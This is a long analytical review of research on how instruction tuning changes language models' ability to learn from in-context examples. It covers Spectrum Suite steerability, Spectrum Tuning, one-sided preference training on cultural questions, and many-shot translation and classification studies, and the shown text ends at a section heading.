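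One difference is how the models generated their 20 attempts. For base models, the researchers started each attempt with a different first token and then always took the most likely next one, which forces the model to try different routes. Tuned models generated 20 answers at a temperature of 0.05, so low that most attempts at a problem were probably near-copies. This greatly affects pass@20, because a model with a 60 percent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt will almost certainly succeed at least once in 20, but its chance stays at 60 percent if all 20 attempts are identical.

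The researchers also extracted the answers differently. A small language model read each base model's output and picked out the first final answer, wherever it appeared. The tuned models had to put their reasoning and answer into separate fields of a data format called JSON, and a program repaired outputs with missing brackets. The tuned models could therefore have lost marks for putting the answer in the wrong place or breaking the format beyond repair.

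The zero-shot scores suggest a shared fault in the prompt or the answer extraction. The tuned Qwen3-0.6B scored 84.84 percent, while Kimi-K2, with a trillion parameters, scored 67.63. Four of the five largest tuned models scored within three points of one another despite enormous differences in size. Mathematical ability can't plausibly explain these results. With eight examples, the larger models were ahead again, so the examples may mostly have corrected the form of the answers.

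Another group's test of a similar model also makes the low scores look doubtful. *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (Upasani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a baseline of 87.56 percent on GSM8K for the tuned Llama-3.3-70B, rising to 94.7 percent with four examples. This is a later version of Llama, but its baseline is 29 points above the score that Munjal and colleagues report for Llama3-70B with 20 attempts. The gain from adding examples was 7 points instead of 33.

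Munjal and colleagues recognise that scoring can change such comparisons. On Math-500, a harder mathematics test, the base Qwen3-14B beat the tuned version by 10.8 points with one automatic grader and by 0.8 with another. They make no causal claims about instruction tuning and leave testing both versions with the same sampling method to future work.

The results on MedCalc, a set of medical calculations, don't show the same pattern. Adding one example to the prompt helped the tuned Qwen3-14B more than the base version (16.1 points against 9.0), but it helped the base DeepSeek-V3.1 more than the tuned version (16.0 points against 9.0). It also raised the base Llama3-70B's score while lowering the tuned version's. Some of the other MedCalc figures look like copying errors. For instance, the base versions of SmolLM-3B and Llama-3B have identical zero-shot scores in six of seven categories, so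 SmolLM-3B's apparent fall from 61.9 to 44.8 with an example may not be real.

### What matched pairs establish about tuning

Since a matched pair shares its pre-training, the 3.9 points that Llama-2 70B lost must come from post-training or from how well the test suited each version. Post-training raised some of the average scores that İrsoy and colleagues measured and lowered others, with changes ranging from −3.9 to +2.2 points. The 70-billion-parameter base model's score rose by 4.2 points from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, so anyone comparing models across generations can easily mistake an improvement in pre-training for an effect of tuning.

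The effect can be much larger on individual tasks. Upasani and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 on Banking77, which sorts bank customers' messages into 77 categories. With 3,850 examples in the prompt, the base version scored 33.9 percent and the tuned version 80.8 percent. On İrsoy and colleagues' 21 tasks, the same two versions were only 1.9 points apart. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), a test of what models know about statistical distributions, tuned versions matched or outperformed their base versions overall in every model family. On several tasks, the base model scored zero and the tuned version scored higher, which may mean that the base model had not answered in a usable form.

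Training, like blending, has uneven effects. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (2026) describes tuning the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on increasing amounts of instruction data. A small amount seemed to be enough to get the model to start following instructions. Further tuning helped or hurt depending on the task, and performance didn't rise or fall steadily.

Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*, offer a possible mechanism, based on a mathematical analysis of simplified networks. Language models draw on earlier parts of the prompt through a process called attention. Some of its weights determine which parts the model uses, and others, called the value matrix, determine what information it takes from them. Tuning all these weights for zero-shot accuracy can damage the model's ability to use examples, while tuning only the value matrix improves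 zero-shot accuracy and preserves that ability. Adding few-shot prompts to the training helped mainly on the trained task and made the model worse at using examples for other tasks. Longpre and colleagues also saw benefits on a test the model had not been trained on, perhaps because their training mixture covered 1,836 tasks.

None of these newer comparisons cleanly measures how tuning changes the gain from examples. That would require testing both versions with and without examples, using the same sampling and scoring, on tasks that neither had been trained on. The closest case is still Google's 2021 pair, LaMDA-PT and FLAN, where tuning on other tasks removed nearly all of the gain on TriviaQA. InstructGPT's larger gains on several tests show that other kinds of post-training can have the opposite effect. These tests also provide little evidence about steerability, which researchers have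 tested separately on matched pairs.

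## Tasks with no single right answer: where tuned models follow examples less

Suppose a prompt contains five trivia questions with their answers, followed by a question about the capital of Australia. The five answers show that the reply should be just a name, but the name itself, Canberra, has to come from the model's training. Now suppose the prompt contains 20 answers that one person gave to a survey on religion, work and politics, followed by a 21st question from the same survey. Information about how people in general answer that question helps only a little, so the model has to use this person's other 20 answers to predict the 21st well.

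The trivia prompt uses its examples for capability elicitation, while the survey prompt depends on in-context steerability. A capable model can put nearly all its probability on one trivia answer before it reads any examples. For the survey, it should start with its probability spread over the answers of many possible people, then narrow the spread as it reads more of this person's answers. The experiments with reversed labels tested the same kind of Bayesian updating, but on an odd task, since few users want a model to call good reviews negative. Many might want one to learn their taste or write an email in their style.

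### Spectrum Suite

To compare the two uses, Sorensen and colleagues compiled Spectrum Suite, a collection of more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources. Many tasks involve predicting one person's judgments, such as their film ratings on Netflix, their votes in an online town hall, or whether they find a text sarcastic. Others consist of interchangeable items, such as haiku or baby names, or of random draws, such as flips of a biased coin. Each task has a description followed by a series of examples.

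They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. If d is the description of the task, the loss on example k is

loss = −log P(yₖ | d, earlier examples, xₖ).

The loss is zero if the model gave the actual answer a probability of 1, and rises as that probability falls. For multiple-choice tasks, they also measured how often the model's most likely answer was right. They averaged both scores over different numbers of examples, from one to a limit that depended on the task.

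A plain-text prompt might have put the tuned models at a disadvantage, as it may have in the weight-blending study. Sorensen and colleagues therefore tried three prompt formats on the tuned models, including two chat formats, and reported the best results. They then ran the same test on eight ordinary benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and a set of film reviews. The table shows how tuning changed accuracy. In each row, the published counts add up to one fewer than the total.

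| Tasks | Comparisons | Tuning raised accuracy | No significant change | Tuning lowered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum Suite | 76 | 7 | 33 | 35 |
| Ordinary benchmarks | 24 | 8 | 13 | 2 |

Two of the seven improvements on Spectrum Suite were in predicting which chatbot answer a person would prefer, which is close to what developers train assistants on. For tasks with free-text answers, where loss is the only available measure, tuning made the loss worse in 117 of 144 comparisons and better in 2.

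Both tests used the same models and procedure, so the contrast is good evidence that tuning affects the two uses of examples differently. But the counts don't show how large the losses were. On the five multiple-choice tasks with full scores in the paper, accuracy averages 42.6 percent for the base models and 42.7 percent for the tuned models. Tuning lowered accuracy on some of these tasks and raised it on others, including the one about chatbot preferences.

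### Why the loss can rise while accuracy barely moves

One of those five tasks uses the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs. Each prompt gave up to 21 of one respondent's answers as examples, and the model had to predict that person's next answer.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | Loss, base | Loss, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.1 | 40.4 | 1.50 | 4.10 |
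| Qwen3-14B | 41.1 | 40.6 | 1.74 | 4.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.6 | 39.4 | 1.57 | 1.76 |

With natural logarithms, a loss of 1.50 means the model typically gave the person's actual answer a probability of about 22 percent, and a loss of 4.10 means about 1.7 percent. Gemma's accuracy still fell by only 1.7 points.

An invented case shows how this can happen. Suppose, among people with similar earlier answers, 40 percent choose A, 30 percent B, 20 percent C and 10 percent D. One model predicts exactly these proportions. Another gives A 99.4 percent and each of the others 0.2 percent. Both models rank A first, so both are right 40 percent of the time. But the first has an average loss of 1.28 and the second 3.73, because the second gives almost no probability to the answers that 60 percent of people chose.

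The survey results fit this explanation. Sorensen and colleagues also measured calibration error, the average gap between the probability a model gives an answer and how often that answer is right. On this task, tuning widened the gap from 1.5 to 22.3 percentage points for Gemma and from 2.0 to 19.1 for Qwen. For Llama, whose loss rose only slightly, it widened from 1.2 to 2.4 points.

Much of the extra loss therefore comes from overconfidence rather than from ignoring the examples. Spreading out a model's probabilities, for instance by raising the temperature, could reduce the loss without changing its most likely answer. The drops in accuracy are better evidence of weaker steerability, but they are also ambiguous. The scores are averages over prompts with different numbers of examples, so a tuned model could score lower because its first guesses were worse or because it learned less from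 each example.

Sorensen and colleagues suggest three possible causes: tuning may create priors too strong for examples to overcome, it may concentrate too much on tasks with one right answer, or the models may have overfitted to particular benchmarks. They did not test these explanations against one another.

### Asking for many different answers

For some requests, users want a variety of valid answers. Sorensen and colleagues devised 22 such tasks with answers that a program can check, such as naming a prime number, a US state or a make of car. They generated 100 answers from each model and counted the distinct valid ones. The table shows this count averaged across the three model families.

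| Prompt | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5.8 | 11.7 |
| Three examples only | 37.2 | 21.5 |
| Description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 |

Adding three examples to the description gave the base models another 38.4 different valid answers, but gave the tuned models only 9.0 more. Without examples, fewer than 20 percent of the base models' answers were valid, and the examples mostly corrected this. Over 70 percent of the tuned models' answers were already valid, but the models kept repeating the same few, and the examples did much less to correct that.

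With the description and three examples, the tuned models produced less than half as many different valid answers as the base models. This is a clear case where tuning reduced the gain from examples, and not just because the tuned models had less room to improve.

Tuned models have similar trouble when a prompt states the proportions it wants. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tests this on three pairs of base and tuned models, with 200 answers for each target. It measures error as total variation distance, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap. If the target is 70 percent A and 30 percent B, a model that always answers A has an error of 0.3. The average error was higher for the tuned version than for the base version by 0.15 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.26 for Mistral-7B and 0.34 for Qwen2.5-7B, although the base versions weren't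 reliable either.

More training does not by itself cause the problem. Qwen2.5-Coder had trained on trillions of further tokens without instructions, and its error was no higher than that of the Qwen base model it started from, at 0.17. The instruction-tuned version of the same coding model had an error of 0.54. Reinforcement learning isn't necessary for the problem either, since Mistral mentions only training on good responses in its public description of its tuned model.

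### Spectrum Tuning

Sorensen and colleagues proposed a different kind of post-training, called Spectrum Tuning, to preserve steerability. It starts from a base model and has four steps:

1. Choose a task, such as predicting one person's survey answers, and shuffle its examples.
2. Write out the description followed by all the examples. In one sequence out of five, on average, leave out the description.
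3. Train the model to predict each output from everything before it. The inputs and the description do not count towards the loss, and neither does the first output if there is no description.
4. Go through the training data only once.

For a sequence with a description d and n examples, training reduces

L(w) = −Σ log P(yⱼ | d, x₁, y₁, …, xⱼ; w),

with the sum running over j from 1 to n. The first output and the later ones teach the model different things. For the first, the model has only the description. If it asks for a random country in Asia, and the training data lists Asian countries in shuffled order, the model can do no better than give each country an equal chance. For later outputs, the earlier examples are evidence about which person or process produced the data, so the model reduces its loss by using them. Going through the data only once makes it harder to memorise particular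 answers instead.

Ordinary instruction tuning usually has only one good response to each request, so it gives the model less practice at inferring a pattern from several outputs of the same process.

The researchers tested Spectrum Tuning on tasks from sources that they had left out of the training data. In 15 multiple-choice comparisons, the Spectrum-tuned models had a lower loss than their base models 14 times. Their accuracy was about the same in 10 comparisons, higher in 3 and lower in 2. Spectrum Tuning mostly kept the base models' ability to use examples and improved the calibration of their predictions. In one of the two comparisons with lower accuracy, Llama's accuracy at predicting which flight simulated customers would choose fell from 42.0 to 33.4 percent, although a later version trained with smaller batches scored 40.9 percent.

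The new models improved most when the prompt had no examples. Given only a description, they produced an average of 36.7 different valid answers, compared with 5.8 for the base models and 11.7 for the ordinary tuned ones. Adding three examples raised their average to 49.2.

However, these models were poor assistants. The Gemma version scored 41 percent on IFEval, the test of following precise instructions, while Google's tuned version scored 81 percent. On AlpacaEval 2.0, their win rates were 5.9 and 53.8 percent. Spectrum Tuning also includes no safety training, so the models try to follow descriptions and examples whatever their content. The experiment doesn't show that one model can combine a good assistant's behaviour with a base model's steerability, and Sorensen and colleagues think the two may be fundamentally in tension.

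In a smaller experiment, the researchers applied the same training to the developers' instruction-tuned models instead of the base models. With a description and three examples, the number of different valid answers rose from 20.7 to 45.2, slightly above the base models' 44.2. The average loss on multiple-choice tasks fell from more than twice that of the standard Spectrum Tuning models to within 8 percent of it. As with symbol tuning, further training on data that made the examples useful reversed most of the damage from ordinary tuning. The comparison did not cover how well the retrained models still worked as assistants.

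### Training a model towards one side of a question

Developers combine many kinds of training, so comparing finished models can't show which kind weakens steerability. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) controlled the training themselves. They steered the models with explicit instructions rather than examples, so their experiment tests a different way to override a model's default with a prompt.

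Dierking and colleagues used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers at opposite ends of one of six cultural dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism. One question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open, which depends on how comfortable someone is with uncertainty. For each dimension, they trained one copy of a model towards each end, making 12 copies. They trained each copy on 219 to 254 questions and tested it on others, including all the questions about work and family.

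They measured three things:

- **Default:** how often the model chooses the answer on the trained side when the prompt doesn't specify a view.
- **Steerability:** how often the model follows an instruction to answer according to a stated principle. A question counts only if the model follows the principle for each side when told to.
- **Recognition:** how often the model can pick out the answer that matches a stated principle. The prompt explains that it isn't asking for the model's own preference, and a question again counts only if the model is right for both sides.

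The table shows the averages for Llama-3.1, in percent. The last row describes a repair that the researchers tried afterwards.

| Stage | Default on the trained side | Steerability | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 50 | 88 | 76 |
| After training towards one side | 100 | 0.9 | 11 |
| After further training on recognition | 90 | 95 | 94 |

The first default score has to be 50 because it averages copies of the model that the researchers were about to train in opposite directions. After only 48 weight updates, steerability had fallen to 27 percent. The final results were almost the same for questions about work and family, although the models had not trained on any such questions.

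### Stronger and weaker training

Dierking and colleagues also varied the strength of the training. In reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the ideal result is

P(y | x) ∝ P(y | x; w₀) exp(s · r(x, y)),

where w₀ stands for the starting weights, r is the reward, and s is larger when the penalty is weaker. If answers on one side earn Δ more reward than those on the other, training multiplies the odds in their favour by exp(sΔ). With Δ at 0.1 (an invented value), the odds rise by a factor of 1.6 when s is 5 and by a factor of 148 when s is 50. A slight preference in the reward can therefore become a near certainty in the model's answers.

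Raising s from 5 to 1,000 moved Llama's default from 52 to 92 percent on the trained side and made steerability fall faster. Disagreement in the training data did not always prevent this shift. When a quarter of the preferences favoured the other side, the strongest training still moved the default to 93 percent, because the reward model had learned to favour the majority's side on almost every question. With a split of 55 to 45, the default reached 70 percent.

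Another method, direct preference optimisation, trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. When the researchers used it on GPT-4.1 mini, the default moved almost completely to the trained side at every training strength. Steerability fell below 25 percent with the strongest training but stayed above 80 percent with the weakest. A model can therefore learn a very strong default and still follow instructions to depart from it. This is the clearest evidence in the study that defaults and steerability are separate, so tests of what a model does by default can't show how far a prompt could change it.

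The losses were also much smaller when the models answered in their own words. A language model rated these answers from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral and 7 fully expressed the requested view. When the prompt asked for the view opposed to the training, Llama's average fell from 6.28 to 5.12, although the same copies almost never chose that view's answer in the multiple-choice test. Their training had used only multiple-choice questions, so much of the near-total loss on that test seems specific to the format.

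### Failing to recognise a view or declining to give it

A model that doesn't follow an instruction may be unable to identify the answer the instruction calls for, or it may identify that answer and still give another. The recognition test is meant to separate these cases. On most questions where steering failed, the model also failed the recognition test. On a smaller number, it identified the answer called for but didn't give it. Dierking and colleagues conclude that refusal accounts for only a small share of the loss.

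That conclusion is reasonable, but the low recognition scores don't show that the models had lost the opposing view. A model that always picks the trained side, whatever the prompt asks, scores zero, because it gets only one of the two recognition questions right and both must be right. Llama scored 11 percent, while random guessing would score about 25 percent, which suggests that Llama had been trained to pick one side even when the prompt asked for something else. Its written answers also suggest this, because a model could hardly argue for a view it couldn't identify.

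The researchers trained the Llama copies on recognition questions for both sides, without steering instructions, to repair the loss. Steerability rose above its original level, while the default mostly stayed on the trained side. In written answers, the average score for following the requested view rose to 6.63. The quick recovery is further evidence that the one-sided training had suppressed the ability without erasing it.

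The repair had flaws. One of the 12 copies kept its trained default on only 35 percent of questions, and another produced very few usable written answers. The recognition prompts were also worded much like the steering prompts, so the training may just have taught the models to respond to the stated principle again. Dierking and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment doesn't prove that losing recognition causes models to lose steerability.

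Their second dataset gives another reason for doubt. It contains political survey questions from the Pew Research Center on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans mostly disagree. One-sided training lowered steerability from 46 to 31 percent, but recognition rose from 13 to 33 percent, so the loss of steerability can't have come from a decline in recognition. Training on recognition questions then raised steerability to 66 percent and recognition to 64 percent, so the repair worked here too.

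### How far this applies to deployed models

No developer trains an assistant by repeating one answer to hundreds of similar questions, as the one-sided experiments do. Dierking and colleagues agree that their set-up isn't meant to represent deployed models, whose training combines many tasks and values. GPT-4.1 mini was already a finished assistant before their experiments and could readily follow instructions to take either side, so ordinary post-training had evidently left this kind of steerability largely intact. The experiments are better evidence about what could happen on a narrow subject where a developer repeatedly rewards one position.

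A second objection is that developers intend some loss of steerability. They don't want users to be able to talk a model into helping with a crime, and a model that adopts any view in its prompt would be easy to misuse. But that is no reason to want a model to be worse at predicting survey answers or planning a flexible holiday. The results with weaker training on GPT-4.1 mini and the recognition repair also suggest that developers can often keep a strong default while still allowing prompts to override it. On harmless questions, the loss looks more like a side effect than something safety requires.

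The two studies tested different skills, which may be why they seem to disagree about how much ordinary tuning harms steerability. An instruction to favour individual freedom states the view to adopt, but a model given a list of someone's survey answers has to infer that person's view. A tuned model could follow the instruction well and still make the inference poorly. To find out, researchers would need to test the same base and tuned models on the same views, once with a description and once with examples. Sorensen and colleagues did include descriptions with their examples, but they tested no model larger than 14 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in the strongest current models is unknown.

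Other remedies change what the model is trained to do. Dierking and colleagues propose penalising a model during reinforcement learning when the mix of views in its answers departs from the mix the developer chose. In two preliminary runs, the penalty moved the answers closer to the chosen mix, but the researchers have not yet established whether it preserves steerability.

*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts even earlier, adding a separate steering input to the model during pre-training. In one test with prompts designed to undo the steering, the paper's 3-billion-parameter model kept 92 percent of the effect, while a Qwen model steered by its prompt kept 26 percent. The method makes control more robust by stopping text in the prompt from overriding the separate input. Few-shot examples are also text in the prompt, so the method does not address the loss that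 Spectrum Suite measures.

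## Hundreds of examples: where the gains continue

General training gives a model no information about how one particular person answered a survey, and very little about a language with hardly any written text. An instruction-tuned model may recognise a request to translate into such a language but lack the vocabulary. Adding translated sentences to the prompt could then keep helping long after the task is clear.

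Testing this takes more examples than GPT-3's prompts could hold. Some recent models accept about a million tokens, enough for many-shot prompting, which uses dozens to thousands of solved examples. As Lu, Jhajj and colleagues recount in *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro hundreds or thousands of examples in 2024. They found substantial improvements in summarisation, reasoning and translation, including into Bemba and Kurdish. But Salim, Carlin and colleagues point out in *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) that the largest number of examples did not always give the best result.

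### Ten languages and up to 1,000 examples

Lu and colleagues tested more recent models on ten languages that rarely appear in training data. Each prompt contained up to 1,000 English sentences with their translations, followed by a new sentence to translate. The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with randomly chosen examples. The scores are in chrF++, which measures how closely a translation's characters and words match those of a human translation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

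| English into | 0 examples | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamazight | 2.6 | 27.2 | 29.0 | 33.2 | 38.2 |
| Oro | 13.6 | 17.7 | 24.8 | 35.0 | 42.9 |
| Ladin | 38.9 | 39.4 | 45.5 | 49.3 | 53.9 |
| Efik | 31.3 | 31.7 | 32.2 | 34.4 | 35.6 |
| Sudanese Arabic | 43.9 | 44.8 | 45.5 | 46.1 | 47.5 |

For Tamazight, a Berber language, the first example added 24.6 points and the next 999 added 11.0. Lu and colleagues inspected the translations and found that, without examples, Gemini had written valid Tamazight but in Latin letters. The test required the Tifinagh script, and one example was enough to make the model switch. Most of the gain therefore came from showing Gemini which script to use for a language it had already partly learned, much as the first examples had shown GPT-3 which task to do.

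Oro, a Nigerian language, uses Latin letters with accents, so the script was less of an obstacle. The first example added only 4.1 points, while the next 999 added 25.2, including 7.9 from the last 900. A native speaker also rated Gemini's translations of one sentence on a scale from 0 to 100. The translations made with 1 and 10 examples scored 0, and the one made with 250 scored 60. One sentence is very little evidence, but it shows that chrF++ can rise a good deal before a translation becomes useful.

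The extra examples probably did more than make the model more certain that it should write Oro. When Lu and colleagues tested Bible verses, 1,000 of them raised the score for Oro only to 25.3, compared with 43.2 for 1,000 Wikipedia sentences chosen by the same method. The verses identified the language just as clearly, so the difference must come from what else the examples contained, such as vocabulary, spelling and style. Translation into English also improved much less than translation out of it, which fits with the examples mainly helping the model write the unfamiliar language.

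Training can put the same information into the weights instead. Lu and colleagues trained Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, on 1,012 pairs of English and Efik sentences. They then tested it with examples from the same collection.

| Gemma 3 27B, English into Efik | 0 examples | 250 examples | Shot gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 19.8 | 29.3 | +9.5 |
| After this training | 27.3 | 30.1 | +2.8 |

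Training on the pairs removed most of the shot gain but barely changed the score with 250 examples. FLAN's results on TriviaQA followed the same pattern, but the model already had most of those facts, whereas here the training data supplied new sentences in Efik. A smaller shot gain can therefore mean that training made the task clear or that it supplied the information in the examples.

### Learning a rule or finding a similar example

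A model could use hundreds of examples to work out a general rule, or it could find the few most like the new case and copy their labels. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024), mainly using base models with about 7 billion parameters. On five text-classification datasets, going from 10 to 1,000 examples raised the accuracy of a long-context version of Llama-2 by an average of 36.8 percentage points.

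They first compared random examples with ones chosen by BM25, a search method that looks for texts sharing words with the new one. On Banking77, a set of bank customers' messages in 77 categories, the chosen examples beat random ones by 51.5 points when the prompt contained one example and by 4.9 points when it contained 1,500. A large random collection usually includes something similar to the new message, so the model may have been finding the similar examples itself. Lu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in translation, where 50 examples chosen by BM25 worked about as well as 250 random ones. These results are consistent with copying, but a model that learned a rule would also depend less on careful selection as the number of examples grew.

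In their main test, Bertsch and colleagues limited which earlier examples the model could use as it processed each example; normally it can use all of them. They divided the examples into blocks, and for each example the model could use only that example's block, the two before it and the very first block. When it reached the new case, it could still use every example. The restriction should have made the model's performance much worse if it built up a rule by relating examples across the whole prompt, but should have made little difference if it mainly looked up relevant examples when it reached the new case.

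When each example could attend only to others in its block, blocks of 50 preserved 95 percent of normal performance on Banking77. With the block size fixed at around 10 or more, adding blocks raised accuracy dramatically, even though that limit stayed in place. Bertsch and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from having more relevant examples to retrieve, rather than from learning a better boundary between categories.

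The test doesn't fully exclude learning. With blocks of 50, a late example can draw on up to 199 others, enough to include most of the 77 categories. The model can also combine information from many examples when it processes the new case. Another of their results is hard to explain by copying alone. With 1,169 examples from Clinic-150, a set of user requests with 151 labels, grouping the examples by label lowered accuracy by 25.7 points. All the examples were still there to copy, so the model seems to need examples from different categories near one another to represent each one well.

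Examples can still carry new information whether a model copies or learns from them. A model cannot work out from general knowledge how a particular bank divides complaints into 77 categories, but a similar message with its label shows part of the scheme. Whether the model copies or learns matters more for how long a prompt can usefully be. *AdapShot* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Zou and colleagues in which models coped with 64,000 tokens of examples when a few similar ones were enough. When the task required all the examples, some models got worse at 16,000 tokens.

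### Why some curves flatten later

Under Bayes' rule, a few examples can be enough to identify a known task, but estimating unknown quantities is slower. In the weighted-sum task that Nguyen and colleagues analysed, an ideal predictor that initially knows almost nothing about the d weights has, after k examples, an expected squared error of

d / (k − d − 1),

for k greater than d + 1. With five weights, the error is 1.25 after 10 examples, 0.36 after 20 and 0.05 after 106. Each example helps less than the one before, but the hundredth still helps.

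Examples can make a partial instruction more useful by supplying what it left out. A description that specified three of the five weights was initially worth only 3.2 examples, because the two unknown weights caused nearly all the error. After 100 examples had largely determined those two weights, the description was worth another 44.0 examples.

Strong models stop benefiting from extra examples sooner on easier tasks. Bertsch and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B between 50 and 3,000 examples from Clinic-150. Accuracy improved at first, partly because the models produced fewer labels that weren't on the list, but it levelled off fairly early. The meaning of labels such as "meal suggestion" is mostly obvious, so a capable model that has seen the list probably has little left to learn.

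Models have more room to improve with examples when the images are unfamiliar. *QCalEval* (2026) tests whether models can classify plots that physicists use to calibrate quantum computers. Five examples raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 44.4 to 84.7 and Gemma-4-31B's from 49.2 to 81.5. All five Qwen3.5 models tested did best with one example and got worse with more, so having useful information in the prompt doesn't guarantee that a model can use it. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that Gemini 1.5 Pro improved roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of examples on nine of ten image datasets, and that GPT-4o improved less steadily.

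Examples can also counteract the priors a model learned in training. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tested this with up to 32 examples, including counterfactual ones. The researchers balanced the labels where possible so that models could not improve just by giving the prompt's most common answer more often.

### A result from mathematics that does not fit

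*Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports gains from adding worked examples, up to 128 of them, even for reasoning models on school mathematics. Such gains would be unexpected if examples stopped helping once a model knew the task. The table shows percentage accuracy on two parts of the MATH competition set and on DetectiveQA, which asks questions about detective stories.

| Task and model | 16 examples | 32 | 64 | 128 |
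|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry, Qwen3-14B | 66.18 | 65.76 | 65.14 | 73.07 |
| Geometry, GPT-5.2 | 75.99 | 74.74 | 75.37 | 75.78 |
| Number theory, Qwen3-14B | 86.67 | 87.96 | 86.30 | 90.93 |
| Number theory, GPT-5.2 | 89.63 | 91.11 | 88.56 | 91.48 |
| DetectiveQA, Qwen3-14B | 75.97 | 74.03 | 70.78 | 72.73 |
| DetectiveQA, GPT-5.2 | 80.52 | 82.47 | 83.77 | 85.71 |

Qwen3-14B gained nearly 7 points in geometry, all of it between 64 and 128 examples. With reasoning turned off, it scored only 65.76 at 128 examples. Models without a reasoning mode were unstable on these tasks and often got worse with more examples.

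Copying similar examples can't explain the gain. Choosing the examples most similar to the new question helped on Banking77, but on mathematics and DetectiveQA it worked worse than choosing the least similar ones or not selecting at all. Two problems can look alike but need different methods, which also misled the models in Wang and colleagues' tests with R1's solutions.

Chung and colleagues argue that the models learn procedures from the worked solutions. To test this, they kept every question and final answer but replaced all the solutions with the one from the first example. With 16 examples, this made almost no difference. With 128, it lowered Qwen3-14B's geometry score from 73.07 to 70.56 and Qwen3-8B's from 67.01 to 65.76. The original solutions therefore helped, but Qwen3-8B kept most of its gain without them, improving by 8.1 points between 16 and 128 examples instead of 9.4. Qwen3-14B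 kept about half its gain.

The scoring may account for some of the rest. An answer had to match the reference exactly, and 76 percent is implausibly low for GPT-5.2 on high-school geometry, so the scoring program probably rejected correct answers in an unexpected form. More examples would show the model more of the expected forms. Reordering the same 16 examples so that each led more smoothly to the next also raised GPT-5.2's geometry score, from 75.99 to 81.21. The published scores start at 16 examples, so they don't show whether 128 worked solutions beat a good prompt with none.

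These results weaken the rule that examples stop helping with a skill the model already has, because examples can still supply methods the model would not have chosen. But the evidence for such learning in mathematics is much weaker than the evidence from Oro, where the gains were larger and kept growing.

### When the information is there but the model can't use it

Adding examples can also fail to help even when they contain new information. Salim and colleagues tested translation between Javanese or Sundanese and either English or Indonesian. They gave two instruction-tuned models, of about 7 and 8 billion parameters, prompts with up to a million tokens of examples. The gains levelled off between roughly 16,000 and 65,000 tokens. Near the maximum length, performance fell, sometimes below the score without examples, even though the longer prompts contained more vocabulary.

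Requests and answers written only in the target language helped about as much as at least one of the two sets of translated pairs, so translated pairs were not essential. Salim and colleagues note that, for the same number of tokens, pairs contain only about half as much text in the target language. Exposure to the language may have helped the models more than examples of how to translate it.

Model strength probably affects where the decline begins. In Lu and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 generally kept improving up to 1,000 examples when translating out of English, while Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B sometimes failed at 500 or 1,000. Very long contexts can also weaken behaviour learned in safety training.

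New knowledge often comes as rules or documents instead of solved examples. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,899 tasks that required using knowledge from 500 long texts. Experts wrote the texts to contain knowledge unlikely to be in models' training data, such as the laws of an invented country or the manual for a fictional drone fleet. Without the texts, one model solved fewer than 1 percent of tasks, so success depended almost entirely on the prompt. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by each of five models, out of the ten tested, as published in February 2026.

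| Model | All tasks | Specialist knowledge | Rule systems | Procedures | Data and simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.7 | 25.3 | 23.7 | 23.8 | 18.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1 | 23.7 | 19.0 | 22.6 | 15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.1 | 18.6 | 17.2 | 21.4 | 11.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8 | 15.5 | 17.7 | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.2 | 13.6 | 13.8 | 14.2 | 8.0 |

Developers have since released stronger models, so these scores don't show what the best systems can do now. The scores also make the models look worse at learning than they were, because a response must meet every criterion for its task, and tasks have 16.6 criteria on average. A model that met each criterion independently 92 percent of the time would solve only about a quarter of the tasks.

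Still, the models often failed to use the texts properly. More than half of the failed responses ignored relevant parts of the text, at least 60 percent misapplied it, and many did both. Setting GPT-5.1 to reason for longer raised its overall score by only 2.5 points. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) reports that twelve methods for helping models use these texts brought limited gains over putting the whole text in the prompt.

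CL-bench mostly tests whether models can apply knowledge that the text states outright. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* traced 71.6 percent of the requirements it examined to explicit statements and only 2.0 percent to implicit examples. The category closest to learning from examples is data and simulations, where some tasks require a model to work out a law from experimental results. All ten models scored lowest there, averaging 11.8 percent.

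## How far prompts still move deployed models

Most prompts given to deployed models contain a request and some instructions, with few or no solved examples. To estimate how much such prompts matter, researchers can give the same set of prompts to many models and measure how much the answers vary with the prompt and how much with the model.

### Shares of variation for prompts and models

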